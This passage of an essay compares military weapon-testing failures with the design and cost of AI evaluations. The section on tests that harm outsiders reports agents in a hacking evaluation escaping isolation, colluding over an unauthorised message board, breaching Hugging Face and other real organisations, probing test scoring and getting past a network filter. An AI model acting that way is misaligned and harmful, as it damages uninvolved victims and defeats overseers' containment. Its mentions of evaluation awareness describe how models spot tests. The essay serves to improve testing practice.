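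The sociologist Diane Vaughan argues in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that the managers didn't knowingly gamble with the crew's lives. Over several years, engineers and managers had found damaged O-rings, analysed them and judged the risk acceptable. Each safe return made the damage seem more normal, a process Vaughan calls the "normalization of deviance". NASA added a third O-ring and heaters to the joints, and the shuttle flew again in September 1988, 32 months after the accident.

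### GPS-guided shells in Ukraine

Excalibur is an American artillery shell that uses GPS to steer towards its target. GPS signals are very weak when they reach the ground, so a nearby transmitter can drown them out. The US armed forces had already faced this problem in 2003, when they reported destroying six Iraqi GPS jammers, one of them with a GPS-guided bomb.

In written testimony to Congress in March 2024, Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, said that 70% of Excalibur shells hit their targets when Ukraine first used them. He said the rate fell to 6% within six weeks as Russia adapted its electronic warfare. That raised the number of shells needed for each hit from about 1.4 to about 17. In May 2024, the *Washington Post* reported that confidential Ukrainian assessments put the rate below 10% and that Ukraine had stopped using the shell. Because these figures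 come from testimony and leaked assessments rather than a published trial, they are better evidence that accuracy collapsed than of exactly how far it fell.

A test without jamming could have predicted the hit rate in the first few weeks quite accurately, but Russia then began jamming the shells. If a jammed shell always misses and other shells still hit 70% of the time, a fall in the overall hit rate to 6% means that Russia was jamming about 91% of the shots. Testers can't predict this share from past use, because the opponent chooses it after seeing which weapon to defeat.

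Ukraine switched from Excalibur to other munitions. Jamming had also affected American GPS-guided bombs, but Ukraine kept using them after the manufacturer made improvements.

### Why organisations fail to use what they know

In *Military Misfortunes* (1990), the historians Eliot Cohen and John Gooch argue that blaming one bad commander rarely explains a military disaster. They look for three kinds of failure in the organisation:

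- **Failure to learn:** it doesn't absorb lessons that are already available. In 1942, the US Navy lost many ships to German submarines off its own coast, although Britain had been fighting them for more than two years.
- **Failure to anticipate:** it doesn't take reasonable precautions against a known danger. In 1973, Israel knew that Egypt had mobile anti-aircraft missiles and anti-tank missiles but was unprepared for the way Egypt combined them.
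- **Failure to adapt:** it doesn't respond well once events depart from the plan. Cohen and Gooch's example is the British landing at Suvla Bay, Gallipoli, in August 1915.

An organisation can often survive one of these failures. Cohen and Gooch attribute the collapse of France in 1940 to all three.

The Patriot case shows why it helps to separate the three kinds of failure. The Army adapted its software within five days of receiving the Israeli data, but it did not anticipate how its own crews would use the system. But almost any defeat involves at least one of the three, so the scheme is more useful for organising an investigation than for predicting which force will fail next.

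Organisational culture may help explain why people discount evidence they already have. In *First War Syndrome*, Long (2010) studied how the US Army, the US Marine Corps and the British Army responded to insurgencies in Vietnam, Kenya and Iraq. He found that culture, which officers absorb through their professional education, strongly affected doctrine and operations when information was ambiguous, but had much less effect when it was clear. Culture often helps officers pick out what matters from confusing reports, but it can also make them dismiss an important report as noise.

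The torpedo case fits this fairly well. When the nets and the recorder gave different results, Newport trusted its own instrument, and when submarine captains complained, the bureau suspected poor shooting. Once the cliff trials isolated a bent guide pin, there was little left to argue about, and the Naval Submarine League calls the bureau's response "notably prompt". This suggests that an organisation can reduce the effect of its biases by running a test whose result is hard to explain away.

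Long also surveys rival explanations. Barry Posen expects armed forces to resist costly changes until civilians intervene, while Stephen Rosen argues that senior officers can bring about change by creating career paths for people with new ideas. The pressure over the torpedo's depth came from Lockwood and King, who were naval officers but outside the bureau.

Organisations sometimes avoid preparing for a task because they don't want to do it. *Soldiers in Cities* (Desch, 2001) quotes a retired US Army officer who complained that "our military is determined to be unprepared for missions it does not want". The Army had captured hundreds of cities in the Second World War. Yet General Gordon Sullivan, a former head of the Army, writes in a preface to the same volume that urban combat was always considered "possible" but was not part of most combat units' regular annual training.

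In *On Flexibility* (2011), the Israeli officer Meir Finkel assumes that an army will sometimes be surprised however well it plans. He argues that it will recover faster if its doctrine allows for more than one way of fighting, its units have a mix of weapons and skills, its commanders are free to improvise, and it can spread lessons quickly. The Patriot's designers had made the software easy to change, but getting a new version to every battery took ten days.

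Flexible armies still need foresight, because changing tactics within days is much easier if the necessary weapons already exist. Crane, Scudieri and colleagues report in *Military Unpreparedness and the Complexities of Landpower 1917-2010* that the historian Michael Howard set a more modest aim for peacetime study, which was to keep doctrine from being so wrong that an army can't correct it quickly in war.

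### Fighter training during the Vietnam War

Good preparation is harder to study than failure because dangers that an organisation handles well leave less of a record. The US Navy's fighter training is an exception, since the Air Force provides a comparison.

In the early years of the Vietnam War, American fighter crews did worse than expected against smaller, more agile North Vietnamese aircraft. Many had trained mainly to intercept targets with missiles, not to fight at close range. The Navy studied its missile failures and in 1969 opened the school now known as Topgun, where instructors flew small, agile jets and imitated the enemy's tactics. The United States had largely stopped bombing North Vietnam at the time, so there was little air combat there. The Air Force made no comparable change to its training.

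When air combat resumed in 1972, the Navy shot down about twelve enemy aircraft for each of its own losses, up from a little over two before, according to *Training Superiority and Training Surprise*, a 2001 report by the Defense Science Board. The Air Force stayed at about two. Training may not explain the whole gap, because the services also differed in their missiles, radar support and areas of operation. But the Air Force found the case for realistic practice strong enough to start its own large exercises, called Red Flag, in 1975.

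The Army also made its training more realistic after Vietnam. Crane and colleagues think its success in the 1991 Gulf War confirmed the value of this change, but they add that victory could easily have hidden the serious gaps the war exposed in reserve units' training.

### The hindsight objection

A fault looks obvious once somebody has explained it. In a 1975 experiment, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of an obscure nineteenth-century war. Those who were also told how it ended thought that outcome had been more likely from the start than those who weren't. In *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962), Roberta Wohlstetter made the related point that American officials had received signs of a Japanese attack, but among many other reports that pointed elsewhere.

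An investigator starts with the disaster and works back to the memo that predicted it, but the official who received that memo may have received hundreds of others. If an office receives 500 fault reports a year and five concern a deadly fault, halting work after every report would be wrong 99% of the time.

The bureau had confusing evidence about the torpedoes, including reports that, according to the official history, later turned out to be wrong. In mid-1943, the submarine command at Pearl Harbor reported only nine contact-exploder failures in more than 1,800 shots, along with over 600 hits. Some captains reported hitting with over 60% of their torpedoes and others with under 10%, although they used the same equipment, so it was reasonable at the time to suspect human error.

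Analysts can limit hindsight bias by counting only warnings that people recorded before the failure, and by asking what checking them would have required.

| Case | Warning on record | Check available at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Mark 14 | Muddy torpedoes in 1938, early explosions in 1939 | Firing through nets and at solid targets |
| Patriot | Israeli data two weeks before the attack | Working out when the shift would reach 50% |
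| Lebanon | Known gaps in training | Large exercises against a Hezbollah-style opponent |
| *Challenger* | Leaking seals in January 1985, engineers' objection the night before | Comparing damaged and undamaged flights |
| Excalibur | Iraqi jammers in 2003 | Firing under heavy, changing jamming |

The Patriot case passes this test most clearly, because the warning was specific and could be checked with one line of arithmetic. *Challenger* is nearly as clear, since the engineers had objected in time and the launch could have waited for warmer weather. Israel's leaders had a much vaguer warning and would have needed costly exercises to learn how serious the problem was. It was easy to foresee that Excalibur would be jammed, but not how fast or how far its accuracy would fall.

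The bureau can be excused for doubting some of the captains' reports about their torpedoes, but not for going into the war without the live firings that could have shown whether the torpedoes worked.

### Cases chosen because they failed

Cases of failure can show how leaving an environment out of testing leads to disaster, but not how often it does. Suppose 100 weapons enter service without tests in some important environment, and ten fail badly. A historian who studies only those ten will find a missing test every time and may conclude that such omissions are usually disastrous, although the other 90 weapons caused no trouble.

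Results varied among the bureau's other torpedoes. The Mark 15, carried by destroyers, was relatively reliable when war began. The older Mark 10 had been in service for more than 25 years when the bureau told the fleet, in January 1942, that it ran four feet too deep. This caused little trouble, because few crews had fired the torpedo in combat and crews could set it to run shallower.

The choice of cases can also hide failures. Crane and colleagues point out that armies look for lessons mainly in defeats, so a weakness that a weak opponent never exploited may never be investigated. A fair estimate of the danger would need a sample of weapons or campaigns chosen regardless of outcome.

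### Environments worth leaving out

An army can't prepare fully for every environment, so its doctrine has to omit some or give them little attention. Israel had good reasons to concentrate on policing after 2000, when Palestinian attacks were killing hundreds of civilians. If a week of policing training is certain to save three lives, and a week of training for open war would save 50 if that war comes, the war training is the better use of the week only if the chance of war is above 6%. The first few weeks of training probably teach the most, though, so even a small chance of war can justify some. By this reasoning, Israel should have given policing priority without letting its other skills decline so far.

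Britain's loss of Malaya and Singapore in 1941–42 raises the same problem on a larger scale. Crane and colleagues write that British planners correctly identified where the Japanese would land and which routes they would take south. But the Far East ranked third in Britain's priorities, after home defence and the Middle East, and never received the aircraft and trained troops that the plan required. Better foresight would not have supplied these forces, and moving them from elsewhere might have caused a worse defeat there.

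Some failures may also be impossible to discover in peacetime. Cancian (2018), in *This Isn't the Surprise You Were Expecting*, points out that armies can't adequately test many of their doctrines without a war. His example is the American belief that heavily armed bombers could attack Germany without fighter escorts. The US Air Force's predecessor gave up such raids only after unsustainable losses in 1943. This argument is weaker for equipment, since the Navy could have test-fired a torpedo at a cliff before the war.

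### How far the comparison with AI test suites holds

The torpedo and its depth recorder agreed because both made the same error. The same problem can arise in AI testing when one language model grades another. If both models make the same mistake, the grader will mark a wrong answer as correct, and adding a second, similar grader may not help. Evaluators need an independent check, as the net was for the torpedo, such as the actual state of a database or a sample of answers reviewed by human experts.

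AI agents can also have faults that hide one another. If an agent usually fails to log in to a payment system, a test of the whole task shows very little about how it would handle the payments. Evaluators can start some tests with the login already done, much as Lockwood's men tested exploders separately by dropping warheads onto steel plates.

Long runs are another problem that AI agents share with military systems. The Patriot worked well for the few hours its designers had in mind but not for longer, and users are letting coding agents work for longer without a break. A developer could compare the longest run in its test suite with the longest runs in its logs. It should also keep records of successful runs because, as with the O-rings, failures alone may not reveal the condition that causes them.

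The comparison is weaker where failures depended on scarce equipment or slow deliveries. Testing a live torpedo destroyed a weapon worth $10,000, while a developer can run thousands of copies of a model without using any of them up. OpenAI's rollback of the flattering GPT-4o update took about a day once it began, whereas the Patriot software had to travel to Saudi Arabia by air and road. Lebanon is the least similar case, because the army's problem was its soldiers' habits and skills. It is more relevant to a hospital or company whose staff lose the ability to work without AI than to a developer writing a test suite.

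Engineers could also predict the mechanical and numerical faults from known laws. The Patriot's error grew linearly with running time, so eight hours of data were enough to calculate the error after 20. AI evaluators have no comparable law for predicting how a language model's failure rate will change when a task becomes twice as long or a request becomes vaguer, so they have more need to test those conditions directly.

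If a torpedo test-fired at a cliff has the same speed, angle and warhead as one fired at a ship, a dud in the test is good evidence of duds in battle. An AI model, unlike a torpedo, can sometimes distinguish a test from real use, so even evaluators who reproduce every relevant condition have to check for evaluation awareness.

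## What it costs to extend an AI evaluation

Adding a condition to an AI evaluation can mean paying to build the environment, run the model in it, grade the results, measure how well people do on the same tasks, and keep the test working afterwards. A test with access to real systems can also harm people who never agreed to take part.

### Building the environment

Setting up a single benchmark for AI agents could once take a person a week, because benchmarks needed conflicting versions of the same programs and different companies' models took their settings in different formats. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) introduced shared testing software that reduced this to hours. Adding a new condition is usually a smaller job than adding a new benchmark. Making a tool fail on one call in ten may take a few lines of code, but building a simulated company with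 years of consistent emails and invoices takes far longer.

Physical environments are usually expensive, but a narrow one can be cheap. In *Measure the Sim-to-Real Gap*, Zhou, Tavallaie and colleagues (2026) built a rig on which a program plays video games by watching a real screen and sending key presses to another computer. The parts cost under $400, excluding the two computers. The rig was enough to reveal a large gap between simulation and reality, as an agent trained in simulation did very badly on it.

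Time is harder to save. Training such an agent usually takes 200 million frames of play, which last more than 38 days at the normal 60 frames a second. A simulator can run the same games much faster. Zhou and colleagues contrast their rig with OpenAI's work on a robotic hand, which needed 19 cameras and a team of 16.

### Running the model

Kapoor and colleagues spent about $40,000 on 21,730 agent runs, using nine models on nine benchmarks, an average of $1.84 a run. Repeating every task under one new condition doubles the number of runs. StressWeb, the set of ten controlled websites, has 149 tasks and six disturbances. Running each task once without a disturbance and once with each of the six takes 1,043 runs per model instead of 149. At $1.84 a run, the cost per model would rise from about $270 to $1,900.

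Costs vary widely around that average. Ndzomga reports that testing one agent on eight of the leaderboard's benchmarks costs a median of about $800 in model provider fees. According to *EarlyEval* (2026), one pass over a coding benchmark costs more than $2,200 with the most expensive of three recent models. The leaderboard has since grown to 29,923 runs, but *Agent Evaluation Reliability* notes that many combinations of model, harness and benchmark are still missing because the tests are so expensive.

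*EarlyEval* tries to save money by predicting during a run whether the agent will succeed, and stopping the run once confidence in the prediction is high enough. On three benchmarks, this largely preserved the agents' success rates and rankings. It is less suitable for finding faults that appear only after many hours, like the Patriot's clock error, because the run may have stopped by then.

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a benchmark of 68 unsolved problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. Each model gets one attempt at each problem. Epoch AI caps each attempt at $300 and 72 hours of working time, which limits the cost of a full run to $20,400 per model. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, and the other four models solved none. A failure means only that the model found no acceptable proof within the budget. In separate attempts with larger budgets, Astra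 solved one further problem twice, at a cost of $405 and $1,384.

#### Why the bill for the newest models keeps rising

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the cost of running the best available model rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year on three benchmarks, which covered science questions, competition mathematics and programming. Over the same period, the price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of about 5 to 10 a year.

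Both trends are possible because newer models cost less per unit of text but produce much more of it while reasoning. If the unit price falls tenfold and a slightly better score takes a hundred times as much text, the total cost rises tenfold.

At these rates, an $800 test of the best model would cost between $2,400 and $14,400 a year later, while a test of a model that matched the old score would cost $80 to $160. Falling prices therefore benefit a company that needs only a competent assistant, but a safety institute's costs rise because it has to test the newest models.

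The exact rates are uncertain. The price data run only from April 2024 to November 2025, and just five to seven models per benchmark set a new record. For the programming benchmark, the data are too sparse to establish that the price of a given score fell at all.

### Grading

A program that checks answers costs almost nothing to rerun. FrontierMath Erdős accepts only proofs written in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can verify each step. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, compare this with First Proof, which accepts proofs in ordinary prose. First Proof needed a pool of thirty expert referees to review 39 submissions, with two or three on each, and would have to repeat this for every new system.

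Making answers cheap to grade can also make the task harder. When an OpenAI model solved a well-known Erdős problem, its written proof was 18 pages long, but the later Lean version was 1.2 million lines. A model could therefore find a correct argument and still fail because it lacked the budget to translate it into Lean. Automatic checkers can be faulty too. In July 2026, Epoch AI removed two problems from a sister benchmark because their checkers didn't detect correct solutions reliably enough.

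Grading a test with a language model can cost more than running it. Ahlqvist and colleagues spent about $10,000 on audits for their experiments with real coding harnesses and $33,000 on having models judge how realistic those audits were. Much of the $33,000 went on judging the same audits repeatedly to check that the results held up.

Evaluators also need to read the records of what agents did. Kapoor and colleagues used a language model to help search their records, and found agents looking up a benchmark's answers online and booking flights with the wrong credit card. They also discovered that one harness had leaked test data to the agent, and had to discard its results after spending a significant amount on the runs.

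### Comparing with people

If an agent fails half its tasks under a new condition, it may have a serious weakness, or the condition may have made the tasks impossible. Testing skilled people under the same condition helps to distinguish these explanations, but hiring them is expensive.

For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR used skilled people to estimate the difficulty of 170 tasks. They made more than 800 timed attempts, which took 2,529 hours. At an assumed $100 an hour, that time would cost about $253,000, more than six times the leaderboard's original bill for 21,730 AI runs. On the two sets of longer tasks, 286 of 558 attempts succeeded.

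*Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* points out that METR averaged the times of successful attempts only, and mostly cut people off after eight hours. Both choices make hard tasks look shorter than they are. Nobody in METR's trials completed the contributor's own task, so its estimated length came mainly from a tester the contributor had recruited. The contributor and the tester were both paid more if the tester reported more hours, although the contributor says they reported honestly.

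Realistic tasks would make these comparisons even more expensive. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that its tasks are self-contained and well specified, whereas most real work depends on earlier conversations and familiarity with a project. To test people on vague requests in a large codebase, evaluators would have to pay them to learn the codebase first, or recruit people who already knew it.

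In its 2025 field trial of AI coding tools, METR paid 16 experienced programmers $150 an hour to work on 246 real tasks from their own projects. The tasks took about two hours on average, so the programmers' pay came to roughly $74,000. That excludes the researchers' salaries, and the trial covered only one kind of work.

### Upkeep and a sample bill

A benchmark can lose usable problems quickly. All 68 conjectures in Epoch AI's benchmark were open in August 2026, but *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) lists 17 as solved by 29 October, many through a single release of proofs by OpenAI. None of the models tested so far had training data recent enough to include these solutions. Later models may have been trained on them, and Epoch AI plans to compare those models on the remaining problems. With 51 problems instead of 68, chance would have a larger effect on the scores.

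Evaluations also need routine maintenance. Kapoor and colleagues had to repair several harnesses after OpenAI removed a setting from its interface. They also found that some providers replace a model without notice and keep the same name, so a score may change for reasons unrelated to the test.

Suppose evaluators want to add failing tools to a benchmark of 100 tasks, and they test five models with five attempts per task. Assume skilled labour costs $100 an hour and an AI run costs $1.84.

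| Item | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Building the environment | 40 hours | $4,000 |
| Running the models | 2,500 runs | $4,600 |
| Checking the automatic grader | 200 records, 15 minutes each | $5,000 |
| Comparing with people | Three people per task, two hours each | $60,000 |
| Upkeep for a year | 64 hours | $6,400 |

Three quarters of the $80,000 pays for the comparison with people. The evaluators could save much of that by having people attempt only ten of the tasks, which would be enough to show whether the condition usually makes the work impossible. The split would differ in other projects. If a frontier model cost $100 a run, for example, the 2,500 runs alone would cost $250,000.

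### The price of realism

Making a test harder to recognise as a test costs extra computing. Ahlqvist and colleagues' method, critique refinement, has copies of the target model help revise each of the auditor's moves before the target sees it. They tried it at several levels, and their formulas give the number of model calls in each turn of the audit:

| Drafts | Revisions per draft | Model calls per turn |
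|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 (standard audit) | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 1 | 2 | 8 |
| 2 | 2 | 16 |
| 4 | 2 | 32 |

The highest level takes 16 times as many calls as a standard audit and costs 18 to 29 times as much, depending on the target:

| Target model | Standard audit | Highest level | Cost multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | $0.93 | $19.20 | 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $1.44 | $33.80 | 23 |
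| GPT-5.5 | $1.53 | $28.00 | 18 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | $0.83 | $23.90 | 29 |

For Opus 4.8, a set of 149 scenarios would cost about $215 with standard audits and $5,000 at the highest level. At the highest level, Opus rated the audit as more realistic than real use in 7% of comparisons, up from 2% with standard audits. That is a small gain for the money, although a large developer could still afford $5,000.

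The researchers paid more than the costs in the table, which are corrected for a fault in their software. Providers give a discount on text that a model has recently processed, but the software arranged its requests in a way that missed most of the discount. For Opus, this raised the cost of an audit from an estimated $34 to $79. The researchers also didn't try cheaper versions, such as refining only the most important turns.

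Longer audits, with 235 turns instead of 30, cost $25 to $44 each, slightly more than refinement should cost. The auditor could go back and try another approach, so a typical audit included five to nine attempts, depending on the target.

The longer audits were better at provoking misbehaviour. In the longer audits of Opus, the worst attempt that kept to its assignment scored an average of 0.28 for worrying behaviour on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.13 for a standard audit. Some of that increase comes from picking the worst of several attempts. For Sonnet, the longer audits had almost no advantage over refinement, scoring 0.36 compared with 0.35.

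The extra turns did much less for realism. Even the most realistic attempt in each long audit of Sonnet beat real use in only 18% of comparisons, compared with 28% with refinement. For Opus and GPT-5.5, the figures were 1–2% with longer audits and about 6% with refinement.

### Testing combinations of conditions

Conditions that are harmless separately can cause a failure together. An agent might handle a vague request by looking up the customer's history, and handle a broken history tool by asking the customer. If the request is vague and the tool is broken, it might guess. Evaluators would need $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ tests to cover every combination of ten conditions that are each either present or absent.

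Software engineers usually settle for testing every pair of conditions. A covering array is a list of tests in which any two conditions appear in all four possible ways: both absent, only the first present, only the second present, and both present. Four conditions have 16 combinations, but five tests cover every pair:

| Test | Vague request | Broken tool | Long task | Request in Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
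| 1 | No | No | No | No |
| 2 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 5 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

In the first two columns, for example, test 1 has neither condition, test 2 has only the broken tool, test 3 has only the vague request, and tests 4 and 5 have both. The same is true of any other two columns.

Ten conditions need only six tests. The first has none of the conditions. Each condition is then present in exactly three of the other five, with a different set of three for every condition. There are exactly

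$$\binom{5}{3} = 10$$

such sets, one for each condition. Any two of them share at least one test, because three plus three is more than five, so both conditions are present together somewhere. Each set also includes a test that the other lacks, so each condition appears without the other. The first test supplies the case in which both are absent.

Whether testing pairs of conditions is enough depends on how many conditions it takes to trigger a failure. In *Practical Combinatorial Testing* (NIST, 2010), Kuhn, Kacker and Lei collected data on failures in conventional software. One or two conditions were enough to trigger about 97% of the failures in a set of medical devices, but only 76% of those in a web browser. No failure in their data needed more than six. Twelve tests can cover every combination of three among ten conditions.

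These figures may not apply to language models, which can fail because of small changes in wording that nobody thought to list as a condition. Covering arrays also make failures harder to explain. In the six-test design, every test except the first has six conditions present. If one of them stops the agent immediately, evaluators learn nothing about the other five. They would need to follow each failure with simpler tests to find its cause.

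A covering array lets evaluators search for failures with relatively few tests. It doesn't estimate how often a system will fail in use, because it includes rare combinations as readily as common ones. Evaluators can then measure the failures it finds separately and weight them by how often those combinations occur in use.

### Why AI tests need repeats

Conventional software usually gives the same output for the same input, so one run per test is often enough, but a language model can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. If a vague request combined with a broken tool causes failure 30% of the time, a single run will miss the problem 70% of the time. Nine runs give a 96% chance of seeing at least one failure, since $1 - 0.7^9 \approx 0.96$.

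With nine repeats, the six tests in the covering array take 54 runs per task, compared with 9,216 for all 1,024 combinations. For a benchmark of 100 tasks at $1.84 a run, the covering array costs about $10,000 per model and the full set about $1.7 million. The repeats make the full set unaffordable for most evaluators.

A single failure under realistic conditions proves little if the agent sometimes fails under ideal conditions too. Evaluators need about 35 runs under each condition to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a 30% failure rate from a 5% one.

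Epoch AI's further attempts with Astra raised the number of Erdős problems solved from two of 68 in the official run to five, but they also raised the total cost from about $20,000 to over $220,000. The attempts suggest how much results can vary. Astra solved one problem in all six attempts and another in all four, but it solved a third in only two of four attempts and the remaining two in one of three attempts each. Budgets and harnesses differed between attempts, so chance doesn't explain all the variation.

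Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) describes another benchmark of open problems, on which every model gets four runs per problem. If a model solves a problem a third of the time, there is a 67% chance that a single run will fail and a 20% chance that all four will. A 20% chance of missing an ability is probably acceptable for a public ranking, but not for deciding that a model can't do something dangerous.

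### When a test harms outsiders

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well an unreleased model could hack, and had switched off the model's cyber safeguards to measure its full ability. Between 11 and 13 July, agents in the test broke into the real systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) says the company discovered on 20 July that its own agents had probably been responsible, and moved to contain them.

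METR's independent investigation, published in August, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test's scoring worked, not to steal the answers.

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed similar incidents in which three of its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, the earliest in April. Anadolu Agency reported that a malicious software package from one of the models, Mythos 5, had run on 15 systems. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September.

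These incidents also interrupted testing. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), Anthropic said it had halted external cyber evaluations and had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks in August. In September, an agent in a training run got past a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI then said it would pause all other training, evaluation and use with tools for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India. A badly isolated test can therefore delay many others, including some that might have found different dangers.

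Evaluators can include this risk in their budgets by estimating the expected damage. Suppose, for illustration, that each run with access to real systems has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a breach that costs its victim $1 million. The expected damage is then $100 a run, more than 50 times the average computing cost of $1.84. Even a risk a hundred times smaller would add $1 to the cost of each run.

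Treating every run as a separate risk could still badly underestimate the chance of a large failure. The 1,200 agents shared a fault in their isolation, so hundreds of them took part in the same attack. The victims also had no say in the test, so a low expected loss for the developer doesn't make it acceptable.

### Live and simulated connections

Live connections give an agent the responses it would get in real use, including errors that the test designers didn't expect. But websites change between runs, which makes results hard to repeat, and an agent with internet access can search for the answers. It can also act on the real world, sometimes irreversibly.

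Simulated connections avoid most of these problems, and evaluators can restore them to the same state before each run. For example, the UK AI Security Institute simulated the outside targets in its hacking exercises, so Astra's attacks on them harmed no real organisation. But a simulation includes only what its builders put in it, and a model may recognise that it isn't real.

Isolation reduces realism more for some tasks than for others. In FrontierMath Erdős, models have no network access, but Adamczewski and Bloom give them an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers, none later than 2022. In an earlier test on other open problems, adding such a collection made no difference to accuracy, so the models may lose little by working offline. Mathematics is an unusually easy case, because the validity of a proof doesn't depend on how anyone responds. A realistic test of an agent that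 negotiates refunds needs a customer who answers and a payment system that sometimes rejects transactions.

Evaluators can also combine the two, as OpenAI did when it gave its tool simulator recorded responses and read-only access to some services. Recorded responses only work until the agent does something the recording doesn't cover. Read-only access still lets the agent send requests to outside systems, which a capable hacking agent may be able to use to do harm.

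A simulation protects outsiders only if its isolation works. A simulation accidentally connected to live systems may be especially dangerous, because a model that treats its targets as fictional has less reason to hold back. Evaluators have to test the isolation before they run the agent, and watch outgoing traffic while it works. For a refund agent, they could run thousands of cases against a simulated payment system, then supervise a few dozen small transactions with the real one to check that the simulation behaved the same way. There is no comparably safe way to use real targets in a test of hacking ability unless their owners have agreed.

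## What it costs to change doctrine, and how the two compare

An army can write a manual on fighting without satellite navigation in about a year, but its soldiers can't fight that way until much else has changed. US forces plan such changes under seven headings. Soldier Systems' *DOTMLPF*, named after their initials, gives short definitions from the Defense Acquisition University. The examples in the last column are illustrative.

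| Heading | Meaning | What GPS jamming might require |
|---|---|---|
| Doctrine | The way the force fights | A manual that assumes the signal will fail |
| Organisation | How it groups its units | A jamming-detection team in each brigade |
| Training | How it prepares to fight | Exercises with the signal switched off |
| Materiel | Weapons, spares and other equipment | Shells with a second guidance system |
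| Leadership and education | How it prepares its leaders | Courses on planning without exact positions |
| Personnel | Whether it has enough qualified people | More electronic-warfare specialists |
| Facilities | Land and buildings | Ranges where jamming won't disturb airliners |

The first row costs mainly staff time. The other six can take years and a large share of a defence budget.

### Writing and agreeing the manual

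Joint doctrine covers operations in which several US military services fight together. The Joint Staff's *Joint Doctrine Development and Revision Process* (2025) allows 300 days for a full revision of a manual. The writing team has 90 days to produce a draft, and collecting comments and meeting to settle them normally takes another 120 days. A limited change takes 100 days.

There is also an urgent procedure for guidance that endangers people or operations. Officials have seven business days to decide whether a request qualifies, and the authors then normally have 14 days to write the change. Reviewers get three working days to comment, and a meeting follows within ten more. The text could therefore be ready for signature in about six weeks.

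Reaching agreement takes up much of this time. The services, the combatant commands that run operations, the National Guard Bureau and the Joint Staff can all vote on disputed text. A member that loses a vote can appeal to senior generals and admirals, and the hardest disputes can reach the Joint Chiefs. An article from NDU Press (2021), the National Defense University's publisher, says people often describe the system as consensus-driven and argues that the armed forces must keep checking whether it responds fast enough.

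Manuals for a single service can take longer. The US Army spent three years on a new edition of *The Operations Process*, its planning manual, according to Roosevelt's *New Army Doctrine Highlights Understanding Complexity*. Stenson (2026), in *Army doctrine writers embrace AI to speed knowledge to the force*, reports that Army doctrine writers now use language models to find historical examples, which could once take days. One officer involved expects the tools to speed up publication, even if they only save time "at the margins". The tools can do little to shorten a 60-day comment period, which depends on how quickly other organisations can study a draft and agree on a position.

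### The Army's 13 years after Vietnam

A published manual can still be inadequate. When the US Army turned its attention from Vietnam back to Europe in the early 1970s, it found that Soviet forces had modernised. According to *Lessons from the Past*, an essay from the Association of the United States Army, rewriting the Army's main manual for this enemy took 13 years and three editions. The essay describes the 1976 and 1982 editions as inadequate and the 1986 edition as "right enough".

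Besides writing doctrine, the Army was replacing conscripts with a smaller force of volunteers. Some ideas in the 1986 edition were so far ahead of the available equipment that many people balked at applying them in full. The Army needed the 13 years to get its doctrine about right, but soldiers had new guidance from 1976 onwards.

Even the third edition omitted important conditions. It assumed that an ally's government would handle security, aid and reconstruction on its own territory, an assumption that held for Kuwait in 1991. Planners of the 1989 invasion of Panama had already needed to go beyond it. According to the essay, the Army later fought in Iraq and Afghanistan with little useful doctrine for the situations it met there.

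Armies change doctrine more often than their reputation suggests. Gallo (2018), in *Understanding Military Doctrinal Change During Peacetime*, counts five changes in US Army doctrine between 1945 and 2001, only one of them during a war. Gallo also finds that civilian pressure was neither necessary nor sufficient for these changes, which is evidence against Barry Posen's view that armed forces resist disruptive change until civilians intervene.

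But Gallo classes two of the five, on counterinsurgency and on a wider range of missions after the Cold War, as changes in principle more than in practice. An army can evidently adopt a new doctrine and carry on much as before. To explain this, Gallo quotes Anthony Downs, who studied bureaucracies. An organisation has put years of effort and money into its routines, including the effort of getting people used to them, and it loses part of that investment when it changes doctrine.

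### Exercises and equipment

Large exercises cost far more than manuals. Breaking Defense (2019) reported that US Army officials expected Defender 2020 to cost the United States about $340 million. The exercise was to move thousands of troops and their tanks across Europe. Business Insider reported that the Army requested $150 million for the smaller 2021 edition. Both figures are planned costs, and the pandemic forced the Army to scale back the 2020 exercise.

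An army has to keep paying for training because soldiers leave and skills fade, and it may stop paying when money is short. *Army cuts training as service is short billions of dollars* (Beynon, 2026) reports that the US Army cut elite schools and unit training in May 2026 to help cover a shortfall of $4–6 billion.

Equipment can cost even more. The Army is buying a new battlefield network, Next Generation Command and Control, which GAO audited from January 2025 to August 2026. Army officials told the auditors that the full set of hardware, software and licences for one division would cost more than $1 billion, MeriTalk reports, and the Army expects to replace equipment every 30 months. The Army tentatively plans to equip 11 divisions and four corps by the end of fiscal 2032 but has no estimate of the network's lifetime cost, according to DefenseScoop.

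At $1 billion each, the 11 divisions alone would cost $11 billion before any replacements, although later divisions may be cheaper than the first. The Army would have needed new radios and computers anyway, so only part of this money pays for changing how it commands.

### Changes made within days

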